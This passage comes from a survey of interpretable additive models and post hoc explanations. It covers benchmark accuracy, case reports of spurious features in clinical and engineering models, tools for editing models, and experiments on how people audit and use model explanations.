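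CoGA2M achieved these ranks without tuning, even though it treats categories crudely, spacing them evenly along a line. But it has a term for every pair of features, so an overseer usually has more surfaces to inspect than with an EBM, which uses only selected pairs. Stronger models have also since appeared on TALENT, where Kumo's large and medium models now rank first and second out of 41.

### Predictions in unfamiliar regions

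An additive model could make up some of its lost accuracy when new cases differ from the training data. To test this, Dimitriadis and colleagues took regression datasets with only numerical features and removed a connected region of cases from the middle of each. A search algorithm chose regions that a simple model, trained on the remaining cases, predicted badly. The researchers then trained CoGA2M and LightGBM on the remaining cases and tested them on the removed cases.

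The comparison of CoGA2M with LightGBM measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse. It used 22 of 40 datasets, excluding those on which both models failed or both did very well. CoGA2M's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22. The average difference was 0.247, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.006.

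Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury data, account for about 60% of the total difference. Without them the average is about 0.10, so the count of 18 is a better summary than the mean. The advantage may come from the smoothness of CoGA2M's splines, the explanation given in the paper, rather than from its additive form. EBMs build their curves from trees, as LightGBM does its predictions, so they may not share this advantage.

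The experiment shifted the test cases but left the relation between features and outcome unchanged, so it does not show how additive models behave when a spurious feature stops predicting the outcome. That is the failure an overseer most needs to anticipate. The splines could also mislead a reader because some had steep bends in regions with no data, so the paper plots the number of training cases behind each curve.

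### Interactions borrowed from a foundation model

EBM software normally selects pairwise terms with FAST, a method that looks for pairs that explain the error left by the single-feature curves. Krishnamoorthy points out that FAST can miss pairs of features that predict little separately but a lot together.

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, propose using a foundation model to select interactions instead. Their method, TabDistill, fits the foundation model TabPFN to the data. For each case, a post hoc method called SPEX hides different combinations of features, measures how TabPFN's output changes, and lists the interactions that best account for the changes. TabDistill counts how often each interaction appears across cases and adds the most frequent ones to an EBM as terms.

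The researchers compared nine ways of selecting interactions on 79 datasets, allowing one to eight interactions. TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 in regression and 3.1 in classification, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. In a separate comparison of six models on regression data, the EBM with four TabDistill interactions had an average rank of 2.3, ahead of XGBoost at 3.3 but behind TabPFN at 1.6.

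These ranks do not show how much error the new terms removed. The datasets were also small, with fewer than 2,000 cases and ten features, and TabDistill may choose three-feature terms, which are harder to plot than the pairs available to FAST. Still, errors in post hoc attribution do limited harm when it is used this way. If SPEX suggests a useless interaction, the EBM wastes a term and may lose accuracy, but the overseer can still see exactly how the finished model uses that term.

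### Accuracy and readability

Exactly additive models have drawbacks besides lost accuracy. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pairwise terms of accurate additive models are too irregular for anyone to check against knowledge of the field. The terms are visible, but their contours and sudden local changes suggest no rule that an expert could accept or reject.

Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), limits each pairwise term to a single hill or valley, which may be steeper on one side than the other. Training selects the pair of features for each term. In one example, a BAM with three terms predicts whether passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. For one passenger who died, the term for age and class contributes −2.01 to the log-odds and the other two terms add almost nothing, so the predicted chance of survival is about 13%.

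The table compares a 15-term BAM to EBMs on six datasets. The first three columns give prediction errors, where lower is better, and the last three give AUC.

| Model | California house prices | Bicycle rentals | Wine quality | Titanic | Adult income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, single features only | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM, 15 terms | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
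| EBM with pairwise terms | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |

BAM is much more accurate than the single-feature EBM on bicycle rentals, where interactions are strong, and slightly less accurate on most of the other datasets. Koike finds that accuracy generally improves as the number of terms grows, so the user can choose how much accuracy to give up for a model that is quicker to inspect.

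The claim that readers cannot interpret irregular terms rests on plots, mainly of an EBM trained on only 712 Titanic passengers. Koike did not ask anyone to find a fault in either model. BAM's terms also overlap. Two of the three in the Titanic model involve sex, so a reader must combine them to learn how the model uses it. And a term limited to one hill cannot reproduce a sudden jump in risk at a particular age. This keeps such an artefact out of the model, but the overseer also loses a sign that something is wrong with the data.

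Krishnamoorthy puts numbers on the same trade-off by counting the separate fitted values that an auditor would have to inspect:

| Model | Average AUC, 40 datasets | Items to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9188 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 3,415 |
| RuleFit, a sum of if-then rules | 0.9118 | 131 |
| Krishnamoorthy's compact models | 0.9048–0.9105 | 120–122 |

By this count, an EBM is hardly easier to audit than LightGBM, and giving up about one AUC point makes the model about 25 times smaller. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the count treats unlike things as equal. Neighbouring values in an EBM form a curve that a person can read at a glance, while LightGBM spreads one feature's effect over hundreds of trees. The count is more informative for a large pairwise table, which has no such simple shape.

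Zhao and Welsch's FlagGAM simplifies the single-feature curves instead. For classification, it allows each numerical feature at most one low and one high cut-off. In data on liver disease, it flags bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of the patients at or above that level, 58% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35% overall. On the six datasets, FlagGAM's AUC was 0.003 to 0.017 lower than the single-feature EBM's.

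However, its accuracy fell least on three of the datasets when the researchers deleted values or added noise. A missing value normally triggers no flag and so adds no points, which makes its effect easy to predict. Adding no points may still be wrong for a patient who was too ill to take the test, unless the model has learned a separate flag for missing results.

### Where parity stops

Even on tabular data, a sum of single-feature curves can fail badly. On bicycle rentals, adding pairwise terms halved the EBM's error. Pairwise terms are not always enough either. *Seldon TFM family* includes an artificial test in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of eight yes-or-no inputs are 1. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, any seven of them give no information about the answer, so a model with only single-feature and pairwise terms can do no better than guess.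 Three of the foundation models in the comparison solved the test.

Images are more like this test than like hospital records. One pixel's brightness means almost nothing without the pixels around it, and the same object can appear anywhere in the picture. An additive model must score each pixel's value the same way regardless of the other pixels. The lower bounds in You et al. describe how the resulting errors can grow as more features interact.

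Additive models have the same difficulty with text. A sum over single words gives "good" the same points in "good" and "not good". Terms for pairs of words would help, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and many meanings depend on a whole sentence.

The benchmarks in this section do not measure this loss, because their designers chose data that suit tabular models. Erickson and colleagues excluded tables made from images when a specialised image model might be the better choice. The practical option for images and text is an additive head. Its accuracy depends on how much of the network's information its named quantities retain.

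## Case reports of spurious features found in fitted models

Benchmark scores can miss spurious features, so someone often has to find them by inspecting the model. The best-known example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes two attempts, about twenty years apart, to predict deaths from pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project trained models to estimate each patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another dataset, their lead was only about 0.02.

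The project also tested a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Using this pattern to decide whom to treat at home would have denied these patients the care that was saving them.

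The researchers did not find the pattern that asthma lowers risk in the neural networks themselves, but inferred that the networks must have learned it because the rule learner had. They could have fixed this, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home. The project chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. LIME and SHAP did not exist yet, so the episode shows the danger of using an unexplained network but provides little evidence about networks with post hoc explanations.

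Caruana and colleagues later trained additive models on the second dataset, which has 46 features for 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They used 9,847 patients for training and the rest for testing:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairwise terms | 0.858 |

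A lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put the old neural networks at about 0.86, level with the best additive model.

The additive model again had a negative term for asthma. It also had negative terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, receive earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone removes the terms.

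In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of these effects on the same data. They estimated that a history of chest pain lowers the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient with the average risk of 10.9%, a 30% cut in the odds reduces the risk to 7.9%, and a 20% cut to 8.9%. The estimates did not depend on the type of model, so the logistic regression of the 1990s probably contained a larger error for chest pain than for asthma. Anyone could read its weights, but the researchers corrected the asthma weight because a rule had drawn their attention to it.

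### Clues in the shape of a curve

The asthma term is one number with the wrong sign. For a feature such as heart rate, an overseer can also look for jumps, dips and flat stretches in the fitted curve that have no biological explanation.

Some spurious features come from missing data. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero, which means that nobody measured it or that someone assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 38 and 125. Caruana and colleagues discovered this gap, which earlier users of the data had missed, from the odd shape of the heart-rate curve. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) report that their EBM fills the gap with a flat stretch that adds 0.22 to the log-odds of death, while a rate of zero subtracts 0.04. At a hospital that records normal heart rates, a patient with a healthy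 rate of 80 would therefore have about 30% higher predicted odds of death than if nobody had recorded the rate. Chen and colleagues corrected this by lowering the flat stretch to about the level for zero.

Other faults cannot be fixed by editing the model's curves. The P/F ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and a low ratio is dangerous. In MIMIC-II, a widely used set of intensive-care records, 60% of patients have no measured ratio, usually because they seemed to be breathing well. Preprocessing replaced these missing values with the average ratio, about 324. The EBM's curve falls sharply at exactly that value, so a patient with a measured ratio of 324 receives the same low score as the healthier, unmeasured patients. Redrawing the curve cannot correct this because the two groups share one value but need different scores. Chen and colleagues recommend coding missing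 values separately, which requires retraining the model.

Chen and colleagues tried two more sophisticated methods, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other data, and both made the problem worse. Both methods placed many of the healthier patients at low ratios, which reduced the predicted risk of sick patients across a range from 0 to 800. This fault affected more people than the single dip and was harder to see.

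Treatment thresholds also affect the shape of fitted curves. If doctors start an effective treatment when a laboratory value passes a round number, patients just above that number may survive more often than patients just below it. Lengerich and colleagues found this pattern for blood sodium, which is normally 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre. The risk of death rises above 145, as expected, but starts to fall at 150, and above 155 it is lower than at 145. The pattern appears in three versions of MIMIC, which cover three decades at one hospital.

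The most recent version also includes treatment records. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients whose sodium was above 150. The risk associated with creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, peaks at 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre and then falls. The use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and at 6. These records are much better evidence of a treatment effect than the shape of a curve alone, but they are observational, and Lengerich and colleagues say establishing the cause would require prospective studies.

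### Editing the model

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing additive models in a web browser. The user loads a trained model and a sample of cases, then selects part of a feature's curve. The tool can replace that part with a straight line, flatten it to the value at either end, set it to zero, or make it rise or fall throughout with as little change as possible. It immediately recalculates accuracy for all cases, for the cases in the selected part, or for a chosen group such as women. It also lists the features that most distinguish the affected cases from the rest, and keeps a log in which users can explain and undo each edit.

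A team of researchers and a physician used GAM Changer on the pneumonia model. The curve for age dropped so steeply after 100 that the oldest patients received about the same score as people 30 years younger. The team raised the curve for these patients to the level for slightly younger ones. In a sample of 5,000, the edit affected 28 patients and changed two correct predictions of survival to incorrect predictions of death, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that women made up a disproportionate share of the 28.

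The team then deleted the asthma term, which gives patients with asthma an average score. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative because the true risk may be above average. The data cannot provide a better number because hospitals treated most of these patients aggressively, and the records do not show what would have happened with less aggressive treatment.

For the same reason, accuracy on past patients is a poor test of such an edit. Those patients received the treatment that made the original term accurate, so correcting the term will usually make the predictions for them worse. An overseer can verify that the edit changed the scores as intended, but needs knowledge from outside the data to judge whether the new scores are medically right. The choice of edit also depends on which mistakes are worse. In a model of sepsis in children, the predicted risk dipped at temperatures of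 103–104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine would work. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. Wang and colleagues note that in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, they might concentrate on lowering scores instead.

People can also disagree about whether a curve is wrong. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicts loan repayment. The model's repayment score rose as the debt-to-income ratio increased from 0% to 3%. Five participants thought this made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five flattened the curve anyway, one of them because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another participant would not make the change without asking a finance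 expert.

Instead of deleting a term, an overseer could delete the feature from the data and retrain the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that this would change the remaining curves, because correlated features would take on some of the missing feature's effect. In the pneumonia data, for example, wheezing could partly replace asthma as a sign that a patient received intensive care. It is safer to keep asthma in the data during training, so that its own term can absorb the effect, and to delete that term afterwards. Any part of the effect already captured by the wheezing term would remain. Similarly, deleting the sex terms from the heart-attack model of Bin Tareaf and colleagues closed only part of the gap between women and men.

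Removing a feature can also hurt the group the overseer wants to protect. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained EBMs with and without sex as a feature to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Leaving sex out increased the prediction error by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Leaving race out of a model of re-arrest in Florida barely changed the overall error but increased the error for Asian defendants by 6%, though the data include only 31 of them.

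### Equally accurate models with different curves

The faults an overseer can see depend on how the software fits the curves. Chang and colleagues compared nine ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets. Four of them, including EBMs and splines, had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, so there was almost no reason to choose between them on accuracy. But their curves sometimes supported opposite conclusions. On the re-arrest data, a spline model showed a large effect for race. An EBM variant that updates the most useful feature at each step showed almost no effect for race and was slightly more accurate.

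An auditor who saw only that variant might conclude that the model treats all races alike. Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect may have moved into stronger features that correlate with race. The standard EBM takes the features in turn, so weaker features get a share of the effect, which makes the effect easier to notice. None of these models shows the true causal effect of race, so the auditor should investigate the large effect but take little reassurance from the flat curve.

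On MIMIC-II, the spline model could not bend sharply enough to show the dip at the average P/F ratio. Its curve was instead distorted between 300 and 600, where it understated patients' risk. Someone who checked only the spline model would have been unlikely to discover that the ratios were artificial. The splines also smoothed over three dips that the EBM had found in the blood-pressure curve, near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these dips to treatment thresholds.

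The same paper gives reason to doubt two of those dips. In a later experiment, Chang and colleagues kept the patients' features but replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from smooth curves. The EBM and an additive version of XGBoost still produced a drop at 175 and a sudden change at 225. Tree-based curves can therefore contain jumps that the outcomes do not justify, and a reader who expects treatment thresholds will easily explain them. Lengerich and colleagues guard against this by refitting the model on 100 resampled versions of the data and checking whether each jump persists. This removes many accidental jumps, but not those the fitting method produces every time.

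### Shortcuts found by post hoc methods

Post hoc methods have also exposed spurious features. LIME, for example, revealed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting". Researchers often call such models Clever Hans predictors, as Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) do in the title of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language, but he relied on the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the person's face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

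During the COVID-19 pandemic, many papers presented neural networks that appeared to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington audited this approach by training networks in the same way, according to a news article from the university's Allen School (2021). The positive images came from one collection and the negative images from another, so a network could succeed by recognising the collection. The networks did well on new images from the same collections, but their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent other hospitals.

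The researchers then used saliency maps to look for the cause. The maps often highlighted the diaphragm, the corners of the image or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, sometimes instead of the lungs. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes two checks of these findings. The researchers swapped the text markers between positive and negative images and found that the networks' performance depended on the markers. They also trained another network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The altered images usually fooled the original networks, which confirmed that the altered details affected their predictions.

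In this case, the test on other hospitals' images gave the first warning, and the maps helped find the reason. The markers were also visible objects, like the planted tags that saliency maps highlighted in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. Janizek warns that a network may seem to behave well if the auditor looks at only a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many images.

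An additive model was not a practical alternative for X-ray images, but the maps contained nothing the researchers could edit. They made recommendations about the data, such as having every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. They also found that changing the network's architecture made little difference.

### Three models of one earthquake

*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) comes close to a fair comparison of the two approaches on the same data. Its models use five features to predict whether the ground slid sideways by at least 0.3 metres at 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. This sliding can happen when shaking liquefies wet soil.

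The EBM's curve for shaking turns strongly negative above 0.51 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, even though stronger shaking should make sliding more likely. The researchers also trained a random forest and an XGBoost model and plotted SHAP values for every training site. In both plots, strong shaking often lowered the predicted risk, which is the same fault. The paper concludes that engineers cannot identify such inconsistencies in opaque models, but its SHAP plots contradict this. Its introduction says more accurately that post hoc methods can reveal such relationships but cannot correct them.

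The EBM located the problem more precisely, because its pairwise terms are separate from its curves. One of these terms subtracts 0.7 from the score where shaking is strong and groundwater is shallow, although both conditions should favour sliding. The training data contain only 35 such sites, and the ground slid at two of them. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor missing from the model, such as soil type, kept the ground from sliding at the other 33.

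They edited only the EBM, replacing three curves and parts of three pairwise terms with shapes that follow physical expectations. The results on the test sites were:

| Measure | Random forest | XGBoost | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. At one site near a river, the term for shaking and distance from the river went from −3.7 to +3.2, and a correct prediction became wrong. Hsiao and colleagues accept this loss because the edited model is more consistent with physics. The loss would be worth accepting if the edited model were more accurate for other earthquakes, but all their tests use data from Christchurch. If soil type varies with groundwater in the same way elsewhere, the original model could remain more accurate.

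An earlier study by the same group shows that an explanation can reassure readers about a flawed model. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024), in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, applied SHAP to an XGBoost model of the Christchurch earthquake. They concluded that the model's use of soil measurements confirmed that it agreed with engineering knowledge. Their 2026 paper cites the same model as an example of the problem, because it predicted less sliding as shaking grew stronger.

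Bin Tareaf and colleagues also applied SHAP and LIME to the EBM fitted to their heart attack survey and compared the resulting feature rankings with the EBM's exact ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. SHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. Its top ten features included only about six of the EBM's top ten, so an overseer who checked only LIME's list would have missed about four.

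Neither these two studies nor the other case reports measured how well people find unknown faults with each approach. The reports show that an exact decomposition is not the only way to expose a spurious feature, but they do not show which approach exposes more of them.

### Faults that readers missed

Each case report begins with a fault that somebody found. The reports do not give the number of faults that remained in the same models, or the number of other models that passed inspection with unnoticed faults. They also rarely count false alarms, such as a jump that a reader attributes to treatment but the software created. The reports are not fully independent, because Caruana is an author of all five papers on additive models of hospital data described above, and the papers repeatedly use the pneumonia records and MIMIC.

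Readers can more easily miss a fault in a large model. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 features and had 4,456 terms, so they presented only the six strongest terms for each of three patients. Those terms were exact, but readers would not have seen a fault that affected other patients, and the same would be true of SHAP explanations.

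A reader also needs to know what a curve should look like. Doctors recognised the asthma term as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. In the original Christchurch EBM, the most influential term combined shaking with elevation. Hsiao and colleagues found this worrying because elevation has no clear physical link to sliding and may stand in for soil type or distance from a river. They left the term unchanged because they had no expected shape to correct it towards.

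## Experiments with people who oversee models

An additive model can show a fault clearly, but this helps only if someone recognises the fault. Researchers study how often people do so by giving groups different information about a model and comparing how they use it.

Overseers in these experiments do one of two jobs. Some decide whether to follow the model's score for a single case, such as a patient or an apartment. Clinicians and loan officers do this many times a day, often with only minutes for each case. Others audit a whole model before anyone uses it, which can take hours but covers every later case. A display that helps with one job may not help with the other.

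### Judging one case

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression, the simplest kind of additive model. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour on those apartments came from what participants were shown about the model.

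In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's predictions, while those who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none. But anticipating the model better did not lead people to use it better. On the ten ordinary apartments, those who saw two coefficients followed the model no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. Both groups would have done better by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate on average than the participants' own estimates.

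An overseer also has to depart from the model when it is wrong. To test this, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which is far too much for a home of that size. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who did not. The table gives the difference in standard deviations of the participants' answers, calculated from the reported test statistics:

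| Experiment | People compared | What was different | Extra closeness to the bad prediction when coefficients were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | Original New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | Participants priced every apartment before they met the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Participants did not guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
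| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms | 0.00 (not significant) |

These effects are small by the usual conventions, but the researchers found them repeatedly, and they are in the opposite direction from what advocates of transparency would expect.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The coefficients may distract people from the odd layout. People who see the coefficients also guess, correctly, that the model will predict a high price, and may then keep their own estimates near that figure. The others tend to guess a lower prediction because they assume it will account for the layout. The second cause cannot explain the result of the fourth experiment, in which participants made no guess about the model's prediction and the difference was at least as large as before.

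The paper calls the first cause information overload, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which gave people few numbers to take in. Another possibility is that a visible rule makes a bad prediction look justified. The warning would have helped in either case. On average, it moved people away from the bad prediction by about a third of a standard deviation, whether or not they could see the coefficients. It may not have removed the whole problem, though. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't fell from about 0.35 to 0.16, which was no longer significant.

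Asking people for their own estimate first also seemed to help. In the third experiment, visible coefficients did no harm when participants had already priced the apartments themselves. This gives some support to Hatherley and colleagues, who suggest the same precaution for clinicians who use AI with post hoc explanations.

All four experiments compare an exact decomposition with no explanation. They give no reason to prefer SHAP, which for a model like this would produce a similar list of contributions, with just as many numbers on the screen. The participants were members of the public, and an experienced estate agent might notice a third bathroom without any warning.

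Post hoc explanations have a mixed record on single cases too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence:

| What the neurosurgeons had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The scan alone | 82.5% |
| The scan and the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
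| The scan, the prediction and a saliency map | 88.5% |

The map's contribution was not statistically significant. The gain was one more correct reading for every five surgeons, which could be due to the extra practice from a third condition. The radiologists in the study cited by Hatherley and colleagues improved by 4.7 percentage points with saliency masks, a much larger gain. Neither figure measures how an exact decomposition would have performed, and there is rarely a simple additive model for images to test.

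The review rates only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of these, according to the review, was an experiment with 118 non-experts that compared LIME with two other post hoc methods. Participants understood and trusted the system more when they saw counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change to get a different result. This result may help a hospital choose between post hoc methods, but greater trust is an advantage only if the system is trustworthy.

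### Reading the terms of a model

In the apartment experiments, the model's two coefficients also helped the researchers anticipate where it would fail, although the same coefficients hindered participants who were judging a single apartment. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this weakness would have been harder to find in an opaque model.

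Those researchers were experts working with a very small model. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors could read a larger one. Twelve doctors from the intensive-care department of a German university hospital watched a ten-minute introduction, then examined eight terms of a GA2M that uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict deaths in hospital. Four terms were single-feature curves and four were pairwise. Two of each kind agreed with medical knowledge and two contradicted it.

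When the doctors had to read a risk off a plot, or find a value with a given risk, they were right 91% of the time. They also judged whether 30 statements about the terms were true, such as that the risk is lowest at a respiratory rate of about 20. They judged 83% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Specialists scored 89% and junior doctors 78%. The doctors typically rated their own understanding as "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, even though they got about one statement in six wrong.

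The doctors then decided whether each term should stay in the model. Their agreement was no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Hegselmann and colleagues explain that some doctors accepted most terms and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only terms that matched their medical knowledge. An audit's result could therefore depend heavily on which doctor carried it out. A hospital could reduce this problem by setting the criteria for removing a term before anyone looks at the model.

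Doctors complained about curves that fluctuated and pairwise terms with no clear pattern. This partly supports Koike's view that irregular pairwise terms are hard to check. But the doctors judged statements about pairwise terms roughly as accurately as statements about single-feature curves, so deciding whether such a term makes medical sense may be harder than reading it.

The researchers also had to make the model small enough to review. The version they used had 34 features, 34 curves and 34 pairwise terms, and its AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.872 for a GA2M with 714 features. Some of the remaining terms still had to be read together. For example, the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and the separate scores that make it up each had their own curve. The doctors reviewed only eight of the 68 terms, and no group reviewed an opaque model with SHAP plots.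 The study therefore shows that doctors can read much of what an additive model displays, but not that they would do worse with a post hoc explanation.

Additive curves can be compared with other formats more directly. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, trained several simple models to imitate one neural network and tested which of them people could use best. The network predicted demand for rental bicycles. The 50 participants were doctoral students in science and technology or graduates who had taken a machine-learning course, and each saw only one of the simple models. The table shows how many succeeded at each task:

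| Task | Additive curves, five features | Decision tree, five features | Linear model, two features | Five if-then rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the two most important features in order | 75% | 58% | 83% | 0% |
| Describe the morning and late-afternoon peaks in demand | 75% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Calculate how a rise in temperature changes the prediction | 33% | 25% | 83% | 0% |
| Find an error in the data | 33% | 8% | Not visible | 0% |

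The curves revealed the two daily peaks much better than the tree or the linear model did, but only slightly better than the rules, some of which explicitly included the rush-hour peak. It is much less certain that the curves were better than the tree at revealing the data error, which made demand appear lower in spring than in winter. Only 24 people saw either the five-feature curves or the tree of similar size. The percentages correspond to about four of 12 people finding the error with the curves and one of 12 with the tree, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Tan and colleagues also told participants that the data contained one error. Auditors usually don't know whether the data contain an error, so a third is probably an optimistic estimate of how many would notice one.

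Most participants with additive curves could not work out what would happen if the temperature rose from 15 to 20 degrees. When the researchers reduced the models to two features, everyone with a small tree answered correctly, compared with only 14% of those with curves. These groups had only about seven people each. The answer can be calculated exactly from an additive model, but a person who has to estimate two heights on a plot may still get it wrong. A tool such as GAM Changer avoids this problem by doing the calculation for the user.

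The curves in this experiment were a post hoc explanation, because they approximated a network that does not compute its output from them. Their prediction error was 1.07, compared with 0.38 for the network, so even someone who read them perfectly would have misunderstood much of what the network did. The experiment therefore supports additive curves as a format for people to read, but it did not test whether exactness helps, and no group received SHAP explanations.

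### Auditing with additive curves or SHAP

*Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, is the only one of these studies that directly compares people using an additive model with people using a post hoc explanation. Some participants worked with an EBM and its curves, while others worked with LightGBM and SHAP plots, which included a chart for each feature and explanations of individual cases. The two models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904) at predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year.

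The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company, six with the EBM and five with SHAP. Participants could explore the data and the model in a programming notebook. The researchers had built in six problems of the kind that data scientists meet in their work, and they asked a question about each. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion:

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
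|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with 38, the average | 4 |
| The same kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded as two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Training data from 1994, possibly too old for current use | 10 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 |

Noticing the last two problems requires general experience more than close reading of a plot. The first four were faults in the recorded features, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 opportunities (25%). The counts combine the two tools, and even if they were separated, groups of five and six participants would be too small to compare.

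The replaced ages resemble the missing P/F ratios in the intensive-care data, which Chen and colleagues discovered from a sudden change in an EBM's curve. In this experiment, the model's predictions jumped at age 38. One participant with the EBM saw the jump, could not explain it and decided that it made sense because the plot clearly showed it. A participant with SHAP ran further tests on age, found that they agreed with the SHAP plot and concluded that nothing was wrong. Both participants took a plot of what the model had learned as evidence that the model was right.

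Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw the output of one tool and could not run anything themselves. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The researchers had preregistered their comparisons.

People with the EBM answered more questions about the charts correctly than people with SHAP. They also reported more confidence in their understanding and less mental effort. When the charts were altered, they were rightly less confident in the model than SHAP users were. With about 50 people in each group, only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more would count as significant, so these advantages were probably not trivial.

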